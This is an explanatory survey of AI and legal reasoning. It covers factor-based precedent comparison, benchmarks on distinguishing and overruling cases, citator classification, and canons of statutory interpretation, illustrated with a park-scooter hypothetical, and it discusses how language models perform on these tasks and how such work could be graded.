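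### Cases as sets of factors

Researchers in AI and law were working on such an account decades before large language models. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, a program from around 1990, compared trade-secret disputes along "dimensions", kinds of factual difference that favour one party or the other. Vincent Aleven's CATO (1997) turned these into 26 factors, which Zhang and Ashley (2026) list in full in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*. A factor is a recurring type of fact that favours one side without settling the case. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if they took security measures and weaker if they disclosed the secret to outsiders.

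Factors are more general than raw facts. If a company kept its formula on a shared drive that every employee could open, a lawyer would record this as "no security measures". Factors can also be quite specific. CATO has one factor for information that a competitor could have worked out by taking the product apart, and another for information that the defendant did work out that way.

CATO also arranges factors in a hierarchy, where factors bear on intermediate concerns and those concerns bear on legal issues. For instance, a lack of security measures bears on whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, which in turn affects whether it was a trade secret. A lawyer can use the hierarchy to argue that two cases with different facts are alike at a higher level.

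Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, built a test for language models on this foundation. They represent each case as a set of factors and a winner. A factor is a *distinction* between the current case and a precedent if it makes the precedent a worse analogy, which can happen in two ways:

- it favours the side that won the precedent, and only the precedent has it; or
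- it favours the side that lost the precedent, and only the current case has it.

The remaining definitions determine whether a distinction matters. Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path from a factor to a concern is strong only if all its links are strong.

- **Blocking:** an opposing factor in the same case blocks a factor's support for a concern if the opposing factor has a strong path to that concern and the supporting factor has only a weak one.
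- **Effective support:** a factor effectively supports a concern if its path is strong, or if its path is weak and nothing blocks it.
- **Emphasising:** a lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it effectively supports a concern on which the other case offers the same side no effective support.
- **Downplaying:** a lawyer can downplay a distinction if the other case has a different factor that effectively supports the same side on the same concern.
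- **Significant distinction:** a distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent cannot downplay it.

### The scooter case by these rules

The city can be the plaintiff in both cases. The defendant is the wheelchair user in the precedent and the courier in the current case. Two concerns are enough: how dangerous the machine is and how much its user needs it.

| Factor | Favours | Wheelchair case | Scooter case | Concern | Link |
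|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | City | Yes | Yes | Danger | Weak |
| Slow | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Danger | Strong |
| Medical need | Defendant | Yes | No | Need for the machine | Strong |
| Crowded path | City | No | Yes | Danger | Strong |
| Delivery errand | Defendant | No | Yes | Need for the machine | Strong |

The defendant won the precedent case against the city. Medical need favoured that defendant and is missing from the scooter case, so it is a distinction. The crowded path is also a distinction, because it favours the city and appears only in the scooter case. The errand appears in only one case too, but it helps the courier, so it gives no reason to depart from the precedent. Both cases involve a motor and a low speed.

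The city will point out that the courier has no medical need. Medical need effectively supports the defendant on the need for the machine, because its link to that issue is strong. But in the scooter case, the delivery errand does the same. The city therefore cannot emphasise the distinction, and the courier can downplay it by replying that both users needed their machines, so the distinction is not significant.

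The crowded path effectively supports the city on danger. In the wheelchair case, only the motor could have done so, but its link to danger is weak, and the wheelchair's low speed, which has a strong link to danger, blocks it. The city therefore has effective support on danger that it lacked in the precedent. It can emphasise the crowded path and the courier cannot downplay it, so the distinction is significant.

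A small change to the precedent would reverse this. If the wheelchair had been fast, nothing would have stopped its motor from counting as a reason to consider it dangerous. The courier could then have replied that the appeal court had already excused someone with a dangerous machine.

Many lawyers would object to how this solution treats medical need. The reasoned answer to the scooter case relied on the fact that the courier can leave the scooter at the gate and walk in. A grader who used this solution as an answer key would have to call that argument insignificant. To make it count, someone would have to add a factor for being able to walk, with a strong link to need in the city's favour, and weaken the link for the errand. The ability to walk would then block the errand, and medical need would become significant. The rules give a definite answer only after somebody has decided how a delivery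 compares with a disability, which is much of what the parties are arguing about.

### What models did with the rules

Zhang and colleagues based their test on CATO's hierarchy for trade secret law. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and used a program, called a solver, to compute the answers from the definitions. Each of the three tasks had 253 pairs: list all the distinctions, analyse a single distinction, and list all the significant ones. The models received the definitions, the steps to follow and a worked example, and for the second and third tasks they also received the hierarchy. The test therefore measures how well a model applies stated rules and requires little knowledge of law.

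| Model | List distinctions | Analyse one distinction | List significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, non-thinking version | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

All the models could compare two lists of factors. The five that reason before answering scored between 64.82% and 92.09% when judging a single distinction, but only 11.46% to 33.99% when they had to find every significant one. The lower scores on the single-distinction task are weaker than they look. The paper describes the task as two yes-or-no judgements, but the printed prompt requires only a judgement of whether the distinction is significant, which random guessing would get right half the time.

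Part of the drop in the last column comes from the scoring, since one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Suppose a pair of cases has four distinctions, as one of the published examples does, and a model judges each one as accurately as it did in the second task. If its errors were independent, the thinking version of Qwen3 would get all four right 38% of the time, and GPT-5 72%. Qwen3's actual score is close to this estimate, but GPT-5's is far lower, so GPT-5 either had trouble combining the steps or faced harder cases in the last task.

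In one of the errors, gpt-oss-120b treated the two sides' identical products in the current case as significant. It missed that the precedent's defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which also supported the plaintiff on the same legal issue.

Zhang and colleagues stress that models reasoned longer when they were wrong. On a single distinction, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the opposite pattern, and hard problems would tend to produce both long reasoning and mistakes.

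These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well be better at tracing links through a diagram. micro1's LegalReasonBench covers models from late 2026 but does not give a separate score for comparing cases.

The test also supplies the factors, whereas a lawyer has to find them in a story. Zhang and Ashley examined whether three small open models represent these factors internally. They generated almost 7,000 short passages that each expressed a CATO factor, and about 900 that expressed none. A simple classifier detected each of the 26 factors almost perfectly from the models' internal activations, but so did a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages. The activations contain information about the factors, but the experiment does not show whether the models grasp the legal categories or only recognize the vocabulary that goes with them.

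### Checking that a precedent is still good law

Lawyers check a precedent's status with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. The main American citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, use legal editors to do this. Several studies have tested whether language models could do the same work.

Overruling is the clearest case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority in the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of each overruling case (median length about 17,600 words). Each model had to name the overruled case or cases, say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, and say whether the earlier case overruled the later one.

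| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The last column is weak evidence of legal reading, because a model could answer from the dates alone. The middle column is harder to interpret because its scores combine comprehension with how readily a model gives a definite answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case far more often than it confirmed the overruling when asked directly, although the direct question should be easier. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times but wrongly answered "no" 55 times. Which failing is worse depends on the user. A lawyer may cite an overruled case after reading "no", but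 will look the case up after reading "unknown".

When naming the overruled cases, models sometimes gave only one when there were two, chose a case that the opinion merely mentioned, or named one that was not in the text. Models did worse on older opinions. GPT-5 succeeded with 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but 35% of those from 1810 to 1881, although the earlier period has only 17 pairs. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley suggest that models have learned mostly from modern legal writing.

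Later courts can also weaken a precedent without overruling it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested models on 239 citations from Paul Hellyer's 2018 audit, which had found many errors in the commercial citators. The models had to classify how the later court treated the earlier case. With five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 79.1%. With finer labels such as "criticized", "questioned" and "not followed", GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 67.7%.

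As a baseline for these figures, a program that always answered that the later court had limited or distinguished the precedent would score 65% on the broad labels, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 citations. On the finer labels, always answering "distinguished" would score 55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 70% of the 30 examples in the most serious category, precedents that are no longer valid.

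Demir and Canbaz rightly point out that accuracy treats all mistakes alike. They rank the categories from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated precedent, and measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one. This distinguishes a lawyer who confuses two kinds of criticism from one who relies on an overruled case. But "limited or distinguished" is at 3, the middle of the scale, so a model can keep its average error low by choosing it whenever it is unsure. If any acceptable label counts as no error, a program that always chose it would have an average error of at most about 0.51. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.53, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.39.

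Legal experts do not always agree on the label, and 46 of the citations have more than one acceptable answer. In one bankruptcy case, a court criticised an earlier rule for its "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. The model accurately answered that the court had criticised the rule, but the answer key recorded only that the court had not followed it. In a more serious mistake, the model took a court to be narrowing a precedent when the court was correcting a claimant's overbroad reading of it.

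The paper describes the models' input as the relevant paragraphs in one place and as the whole opinion in another. The difference matters because much of a citator editor's work is finding the relevant passage, which is sometimes in a footnote.

In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) tested whether AI can tell if Supreme Court decisions support a layperson's claim about the law, refute it, or once supported it but have since been overruled. They used language models to write and filter 6,294 claims from expert summaries of 3,299 cases, and human annotators checked the 500 used for testing. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 60.0% of the test claims from memory and 57.4% with web search. Always answering "supported" would score 56%, since 280 of the 500 claims are supported.

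*CaseFacts* is more useful for its joint score, which multiplies the verdict score by a score for finding the right cases. The second score is zero if the model's top five cases include fewer than half of the relevant ones. GPT-4o's joint score was 0.185 from memory and 0.169 with search, so when it was right about the law, it usually could not identify the decisions that supported its answer. Putta and colleagues attribute the lower score with search to irrelevant cases in the search results, including some outside the permitted list. The gap is small and GPT-4o is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about search in general.

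An LLM judge used to grade legal argument may also miss that a cited case has been overruled. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether such judges notice that a newer document has replaced a cited one. With a correct record of replacements, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than when they had only the texts, and they usually didn't mention the missing entries. Labelling the record as incomplete brought three of the four judges most of the way back to their results with the texts alone, including the false alarms. Citators also have gaps, so giving an LLM judge a citator report could make it less likely to notice an overruling that the citator missed.

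### How far precedent constrains a court

A precedent's current validity can be checked in the record. It is harder to judge whether a court has properly followed or distinguished a valid precedent, because that depends on how strictly precedents bind, and legal theorists disagree about this.

Karl Llewellyn, a leading American legal realist, told law students in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that there are two doctrines of precedent. A lawyer reads an unwelcome case strictly, confining it to its facts, and a welcome one loosely, taking the broadest rule in the opinion. Llewellyn thought both doctrines were respectable, and that a judge could use both in the same opinion. The city's lawyer would say that the appeal court excused a slow wheelchair whose user had a medical need for it, while the courier's lawyer would say that the court excused slow machines.

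If Llewellyn is right, a grader can check that a reading fits the judgment and that the writer sticks to it, but cannot mark the strict reading right and the loose one wrong, or the reverse. A rubric that lists only one of them as "the holding" would wrongly penalize an argument that uses the other.

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), are sceptical about analogy. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so a judge needs a rule or a moral principle to pick out the likenesses that matter. The judge is then either applying the rule or reasoning about what would be right, as anyone might, and in the second case the resemblance between the cases adds nothing. On this view, precedents constrain later courts only by laying down rules, and a court that "distinguishes" a precedent whose rule covers the case before it is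 changing that rule.

A grader who accepted this would look for the rule the appeal court announced and check whether the facts fall under it. If the rule was that slow machines are not vehicles, the courier must win, however crowded the path. The grader would mark an answer wrong if it found for the city, even after carefully comparing the scooter with the wheelchair. This gives graders something definite to check, but it fits legal practice badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common lawyers regard distinguishing as part of applying the law, and let lower courts distinguish rulings they have no power to change.

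The philosopher John Horty tries to explain how precedents can constrain courts and still leave room for distinguishing. Horty (2015), in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, argues that courts gradually build up a shared ranking of reasons and do not make rules. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives a compact formal version of this "reason model". A precedent is a triple,

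c = (s, X, x),

where s is the set of factors in the case, x is the winning side, and X is the court's reason, a set of factors that favour the winner. By deciding for x on the basis of X, the court ranks X above the factors in s that favoured the loser. A later decision must be consistent with all the rankings that earlier ones have set.

Suppose the appeal court excused the wheelchair user because the machine was slow. By doing so, it ranked low speed above having a motor. If the courier had ridden on an empty path, the city's only factor would have been the motor. To rule for the city, the court would have had to rank the motor above low speed, contradicting the precedent, so the courier would have to win. On a crowded path, the court may decide either way, because no earlier court has ranked low speed above crowding. But if it finds for the city, it has to rely at least partly on the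 crowd.

Now suppose the appeal court relied on medical need. Its decision establishes that medical need outweighs the motor, but not whether low speed does, so the trial court could fine the courier even if the path was empty.

The 2022 paper also defines a stricter variant, the "result model", which treats all the factors favoring the winning side as the court's reason. Under this model, the wheelchair decision means that low speed and medical need *together* outweigh the motor. The decision binds only in cases at least as strong for the defendant. The courier has no medical need, so the trial court is again not bound. The result model is close to Llewellyn's strict reading.

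The reason model also supports the two formal limits on distinguishing, which might otherwise look arbitrary. Horty proved that the model is equivalent to an account in which courts may narrow earlier rules as long as the narrower rules still support the earlier results. A court that respects the ranking will therefore stay within those limits.

Using the reason model, a grading program can determine exactly whether a proposed decision contradicts a precedent, given the factors and the earlier court's reason. It would reject an opinion that fined the courier simply because the scooter has a motor, if the appeal court had relied on low speed. Zhang and colleagues' solver could not make this check because their cases record the factors and the winner but not the court's reason. Their method instead shows which differences give a lawyer the best material for argument, which is a separate skill.

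On the crowded path, opinions for the courier and for the city can both pass this check. Passing is also no evidence that a model follows precedent in its own decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the facts of past cases made a model less likely to reach those cases' outcomes.

The check also depends on choices that the reason model takes as given. Someone has to decide that low speed is a factor and that the colour red is not, and Alexander and Sherwin could fairly say that this choice involves ordinary moral reasoning. Someone also has to identify the earlier court's reason. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, describes how courts sometimes escape a precedent by rereading it so that it depends on a fact the earlier judges did not give as a reason. For example, the trial court might say that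 the wheelchair case was always about medical need, even though the appeal court mentioned only speed. Mullins argues that this practice exposes the reason model to criticism from opposite directions. A grader who had fixed the appeal court's reason in advance would mark the rereading as a mistake, even though judges do this themselves.

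## Canons of statutory interpretation as a test of AI argument

The park ordinance covers scooters only if they count as an "other vehicle". American lawyers use canons to argue about such words, while German lawyers use a shorter list of recognised methods. A grader can check whether an answer states a canon correctly and whether the canon fits the text. The choice between two canons that both fit is much harder to grade, and lawyers have disagreed for decades about how often judges face that choice.

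### Kinds of canon

Lawyers distinguish linguistic canons, which concern ordinary language, from substantive canons, which favour an outcome. The rule of lenity towards the accused, for example, is substantive. Some scholars doubt that the division is sharp, but it matters for grading because a survey of ordinary readers can count for or against a linguistic canon but is mostly irrelevant to a substantive one.

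The linguistic canon most relevant to the scooter is *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). When a general word follows a list of particular things, the reader limits it to things of the same kind. The idea is at least as old as Roman law. *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?* (Chen, 2025) cites a passage from Justinian's *Digest* in which a legacy of certain wines "and all sweet things" includes only sweet drinks. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) describes a Pennsylvania case about a school's definition of "weapon", which listed items such as knives, guns and explosives, followed by any other "tool, instrument or implement" that could cause serious injury. In 2017 a court held that a sharpened pencil was not a weapon, because the listed items had metal blades, fired projectiles or were otherwise traditional weapons.

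Judges also read a word in the context of the whole statute and ask what the statute is for. Textualists find the meaning mainly in the words, while purposivists give more weight to the law's goals.

German lawyers usually trace their scheme to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, and Karl Larenz gave it its best-known modern form. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, sets out Larenz's four canons:

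- **Grammatical** interpretation follows general usage, or a special usage that the statute itself adopts.
- **Systematic** interpretation looks at context, including the arrangement of the statute and its consistency with other provisions.
- **Historical** interpretation follows what the legislator intended.
- **Objective-teleological** interpretation considers the subject the statute regulates and the legal and ethical principles behind it, without relying on what the legislator intended.

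The American and German schemes overlap only partly. An argument about a law's purpose could be historical in the German scheme if it relies on the legislator's intention, or objective-teleological if it does not. The American rule of lenity has no counterpart among the four German canons. German lawyers do not agree on the canons' exact definitions, so Ringe had to settle them before testing any model.

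### Four canons and one scooter

The ordinance bans any "car, motorcycle or other vehicle". Each side can find something in nearly every canon.

| Canon | For the city | For the courier | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | A vehicle carries people or goods, and a scooter carries a person | "Vehicle" brings traffic to mind, not scooters | City |
| *Ejusdem generis* | All three machines have motors and carry people | Cars and motorcycles are fast road machines, and this scooter is slow | Courier |
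| Purpose | The ban protects people on foot | The ban keeps out noise and fumes | Depends on the purpose |
| Lenity | It applies only to real ambiguity in a penal law | Any doubt about a penal law goes to the accused | Courier |

The ordinary meaning of "vehicle" helps the city, but not decisively. If carrying a person were enough to make something a vehicle, a pram would be one too, and few people would expect the city to fine parents for using one.

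The list helps the courier because it gives a reason to read "vehicle" more narrowly than a dictionary might. Under the canon, a lawyer looks for a kind that cars and motorcycles share, but the canon does not settle how broad that kind is. The scooter belongs if the kind is "machines with motors", but probably not if it is "machines that need a licence and a road".

A law's purpose can override an obvious reading of its words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses a similar ordinance to ask whether an ambulance is a "vehicle". In everyday speech it clearly is, but a ban meant to keep park users safe should hardly stop an ambulance from reaching one of them. Purpose is less help with the scooter until somebody shows which purpose the city had, because a slow electric scooter does little to spoil the quiet of a park but can still knock somebody over.

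Lenity favours the courier only if real doubt remains after the judge has considered the other arguments. The city might also reply that a park fine is not a criminal penalty.

### Canons in opposing pairs

Karl Llewellyn, who taught that there were two doctrines of precedent, made a similar argument about canons in 1950. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, he wrote that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point" and listed them in pairs, as thrusts and parries. The cases Martínez collected show how such pairs work.

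Under *expressio unius*, the mention of some things excludes others. In 1938 Virginia's highest court held that a law against letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose did not cover dogs or fowl. The opposing canon treats a list as a set of examples. A federal appeals court read sentencing guidelines this way in 2019. The guidelines counted a defendant's earlier sentences, "including" one particular type, and the court held that they did not exclude other types.

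*Ejusdem generis* also has a competing canon, that general words must have some effect. Virginia once exempted sellers of ice, wood, meat, milk and various other goods "or other family supplies of a perishable nature" from needing a pedlar's licence. In 1918 the state's highest court held that the exemption plainly covered all perishable family supplies, including bread. The city could use this canon to argue that "other vehicle" must add something to "car" and "motorcycle". The courier could fairly answer that the words add trucks and buses even on the narrow reading.

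Chen's main example is a pair of canons about phrases at the end of a list. Under the last-antecedent rule, such a phrase modifies only the item just before it, while under the series-qualifier canon it modifies every item. The US Supreme Court relied on the last-antecedent rule in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) and on the series-qualifier canon in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), both in majority opinions by Justice Sonia Sotomayor.

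Neither canon includes a rule for when it applies. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Lockhart*, imagined a friend who hopes to meet an actor, director or producer "involved with the new Star Wars movie". The friend clearly means somebody from that film. But if she hopes to meet a president, a Supreme Court justice or an actor involved with Star Wars, the president need not be involved with Star Wars. The two sentences have the same grammar, but a listener understands them differently because of what people generally know about presidents and film crews.

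#### Replies to Llewellyn

Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, the leading defenders of canons, reply in *Reading Law* (2012) that canons are generalisations that depend on context and have exceptions. If so, two canons can conflict in the abstract even when only one suits the case at hand. Michael Sinclair re-examined the examples Llewellyn cited for the first seven pairs and concluded in 2005 that they undermine the claim that a judge can pick a canon to suit any end.

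Chen thinks the argument depends on what a canon is supposed to do. If a canon is a presumption, it gives the judge a reason to prefer one reading, and opposing canons conflict until someone ranks them. If it is only a permission, it shows that a reading is linguistically possible, and two canons can permit different readings without contradiction. Some scholars hope to rank canons by measuring which ones match common usage. Chen believes this will fail and proposes treating canons as suggestions that prompt judges to consider readings they might have missed and look for evidence of them.

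These views imply different grading standards. If *ejusdem generis* is a permission, a candidate who cites it has shown only that the narrow reading of "vehicle" is available, and still has to argue for that reading. If it is a presumption, the city has to rebut the narrow reading once the candidate cites the canon. The Congressional Research Service's definition of canons as presumptions favours the second standard, but a grader who adopts it is taking a side between the two views.

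Martínez tested Llewellyn's claim on readers. If the canons in each pair were equally good, people reading the disputed texts should split about evenly. Martínez took 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning, usually by relying on one canon over the opposing one, and asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people how they understood the words. On average, 75% to 80% agreed on a reading. In 143 of the disputes (79.4%), the court had chosen the reading that most lawyers preferred.

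So the choice within each pair is not random, at least in these cases. But about a quarter of readers rejected the majority reading of texts that a judge had called plain. Martínez also excluded cases where the judge admitted the text was ambiguous, and agreement might be much lower in those.

Readers were least likely to accept *ejusdem generis*. When a court had used it to narrow a general word, only 44.8% of lawyers on average agreed with the court. When a court had refused to narrow the word because general words must operate on something, 80.4% agreed. This counts against the courier, whose best linguistic argument is of this type, but it is weak evidence about any one ordinance because the study had only about 11 disputes for each canon. In an earlier experiment that Martínez cites, ordinary people followed *ejusdem generis* when they read "gin, bourbon, vodka, tequila, rum, and other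 beverages" as excluding orange juice. The drinks on that list have an obvious common feature, which litigated lists may lack.

### Whether judges must use a particular method

American judges often cite canons. Martínez reports Nina Mendelson's finding that, in the first decade of the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts, majority opinions on statutory meaning tended to refer to at least one. Anita Krishnakumar found that the same court relied on text and plain meaning in nearly half of its majority opinions between 2005 and 2017. By Martínez's count, dictionaries now appear in about 20% of Supreme Court cases, up from under 5% in the 1960s.

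Judges who cite canons often may not be using them to decide cases. Krishnakumar has suggested that the justices may cite canons to justify results they reached on other grounds. Abbe Gluck and Richard Posner surveyed 42 federal appeal judges and had the same impression of linguistic canons in particular. Martínez found no significant difference in the political direction of outcomes between judges of different political leanings, which is some evidence against deliberate manipulation. But the analysis relied on a language model's judgements and covered only how judges decided cases, not which cases they chose to hear.

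Federal courts do not generally treat interpretive method as binding precedent. If the Supreme Court reads a statute in light of its purpose, lower courts must accept that reading but need not use the same method for other statutes. Some state courts do follow a set method. In 1993 Oregon's supreme court told judges to consider text and context first, then legislative history, then general maxims. Texas courts start with the plain meaning and stop there if the text is unambiguous. According to Martínez, they do so even though the Texas legislature permits them to consider legislative history and the consequences of a reading.

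William Baude and Stephen Sachs argue in *The Law of Interpretation* (2017) that rules for reading legal texts can themselves be law, but they don't claim this status for every canon. In a passage that Chen quotes, they write that linguistic canons "stand or fall by their accuracy in reflecting relevant linguistic practices". Judges can use other background rules to decide questions that a statute's language doesn't settle. On this view, evidence that people don't read lists as *ejusdem generis* predicts would be a reason to abandon that canon, but evidence that ordinary readers never resolve doubts in favour of the accused would not count against lenity, because its authority comes from law.

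The jurisdiction therefore affects what a grader may penalise. In a federal case, an answer that argues mainly from a statute's purpose uses a method that many judges reject but no binding rule forbids. In Texas, an answer that relied on legislative history to depart from clear statutory text would misstate how the state's courts interpret statutes.

### Recognising, applying and choosing a canon

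A test of canons could measure three abilities. A model recognises a canon if it identifies where a judge argued from the list in a judgment. It applies *ejusdem generis* to the park ordinance if it works out what cars and motorcycles have in common and whether a scooter shares it. It chooses among canons if it decides whether the list should outweigh the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" and gives a good reason.

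#### Recognition

Most existing tests measure whether a model can recognize an interpretive method. LegalBench (Guha et al., 2023) includes two of them. In both, the model reads a paragraph from an appeal court's opinion. In one task it says whether the judge relies on the ordinary meaning of a term, and in the other whether the judge relies on a dictionary definition. When the judge writes "plain meaning" or cites Webster's, the model can answer almost from those words alone.

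Ringe's benchmark is more demanding. It uses 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court, which a doctoral researcher in law annotated sentence by sentence. The model receives two marked sentences, one containing the court's reading of a statute and the other a possible argument for that reading. The task is to determine whether the second sentence supports the first and, for each of Larenz's canons, whether the second sentence uses it.

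The pairing is necessary because the same sentence can fall under different canons depending on what the court is trying to prove. In one decision, the court quoted the word "redetermination" from section 46 of the electoral statute as context for interpreting section 37. This made the argument systematic, although the quotation looks like a grammatical argument about section 46.

Ringe tested four models, each with expert-written instructions and with a version of them that software had tried to improve. The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive examples it finds. Since a quarter of the examples for each canon are positive, a program that always answered "yes" would score 40.

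| Canon | Mean F1 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 82.9 | 78.1–89.2 |
| Objective-teleological | 70.9 | 62.7–77.8 |
| Historical | 70.2 | 62.0–84.7 |
| Systematic | 58.4 | 47.1–70.8 |

Ringe's overall scores, from 70.4 to 79.2, are higher than these results suggest because they average seven tasks, only four of which concern canons. Models scored above 93 on one of the other tasks, which was to notice when a court was relying on an earlier decision instead of making its own claim. The average for the canons alone is about 71.

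The errors suggest that models often relied on surface clues. They tended to label a sentence grammatical if it contained *Wortlaut*, the German for "wording", and systematic if it cited any second provision. They also missed systematic arguments that cited no other provision, and sentences that continued an argument without repeating its key words. In a scooter judgment, for example, such a model would spot "the wording of the ordinance" but might miss an implicit comparison between the scooter and the other machines on the list.

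Ringe tested DeepSeek-V4 in two sizes, MiniMax M3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but none of the strongest closed models, so the results may not show how well the best models perform. The test set for each canon has only about 30 positive examples, and one person assigned all the labels. Some recognition tasks may not need a strong model. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) studied Czech court decisions and found that ModernBERT, a small model, was slightly better than the much larger Llama 3.1 8B at detecting whether a legal argument was present.

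Ringe's test measures only whether a model can recognize when a court used a canon, so even a perfect score would not mean that the model can tell good interpretation from bad. Larenz's full definition of historical interpretation limits which statements count as evidence of what the legislator intended. Ringe left out this limit, partly because applying it would have meant judging whether the court had interpreted soundly.

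#### Application

No published benchmark appears to give a model a named canon and an unfamiliar text and grade only how it applies the canon to the text. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used canon-like instructions to make models agree more often about whether a response followed an AI system's own rules, but models can agree on a wrong reading.

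Chen tested whether four canons changed how more than 1,500 English speakers interpreted ambiguous texts. *Ejusdem generis* and *expressio unius* changed some readings, while *noscitur a sociis* and the last-antecedent rule had no apparent effect. The experiment could be adapted for models by presenting the park ordinance with and without *ejusdem generis*. The grader would check whether the canon changed the model's reading and whether the model identified a category that includes both cars and motorcycles.

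#### Choice

There also seems to be no test in which models choose between named canons and defend the choice. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) includes the question of whether legal interpretation should follow the text or the purpose behind it. The answer would be a general stance, and a lawyer with either stance would still have to decide about the scooter.

Martínez's study comes closest. Seven OpenAI models answered the same questions about the 180 disputes that the human readers had answered. The reasoning model o3 agreed with the majority of lawyers in 140 disputes, three fewer than the judges did. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of non-lawyers in 140, one more than the judges did. Memorization of the cases probably doesn't explain these results, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o could rarely name the case and did about as well when they couldn't.

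However, the models answered only yes or no. Each answer favoured one canon's reading over the other's, but the models did not have to name a canon or give a reason, so they could have succeeded through a general feel for English, without knowing that canons exist. In many of the disputes where a court had used *ejusdem generis* or the last-antecedent rule, the model read the words as most people do, and the court did not. A grader who used the court's reading as the answer key would have marked the model wrong in those disputes.

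### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning

Researchers have studied ordinary meaning more directly, partly because judges have begun asking chatbots about it. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not help much. A definition that required landscaping to improve a yard's appearance would exclude levelling the ground to prevent flooding, which Newsom had once done at home and thought of as landscaping. He therefore asked chatbots what the word meant. In a later case, he repeatedly asked several models about the phrase "physically restrained" and looked for what their answers had in common.

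In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman object that a chat window gives a single answer from a single model and hides how much the answers vary. They also worry that judges will turn to chatbots mainly in hard cases, where the models may be more likely to fail. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* makes the more basic objection that a judge who asks for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer.

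*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' answers depend on how a question is asked. The study used 138 invented insurance disputes, each with about 30 human judgements from an earlier study. In one, a driver's policy covers car accessories and an accident damages the driver's GPS unit. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, using nine forms of the question. Some only reversed the order of "yes or no" or swapped options A and B. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was covered, or with a statement that the policyholder was not.

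Of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine forms. Some models hardly responded to the facts. Three gave the same answer in every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

Requiring nine matching answers is a strict test. People would also stumble over a question such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict under all nine forms in only five of the 138 disputes, but under at least seven forms in 125. Even without the four most troublesome forms, the remaining five produced a unanimous verdict only 33% of the time across all the models.

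GPT-4 also came closest to the human judgements. For the plain question, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the policyholder was covered (R² = 0.60). With a cut-off fitted to the human data, they predicted the majority's answer 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". But some of its errors were large. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the walls. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the sculptor was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

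Martínez found almost the same accuracy for GPT-4, which matched non-lawyers in 83.4% of the disputes where they had a clear majority view. Martínez notes that judges did about as well and concludes that models could be useful supplements. Purushothama and colleagues argue instead that a tool for interpreting legal texts is not much use if it is wrong one time in six. Their concern about wording is harder to answer, because a litigant could keep rephrasing the question until a model gave the answer they wanted.

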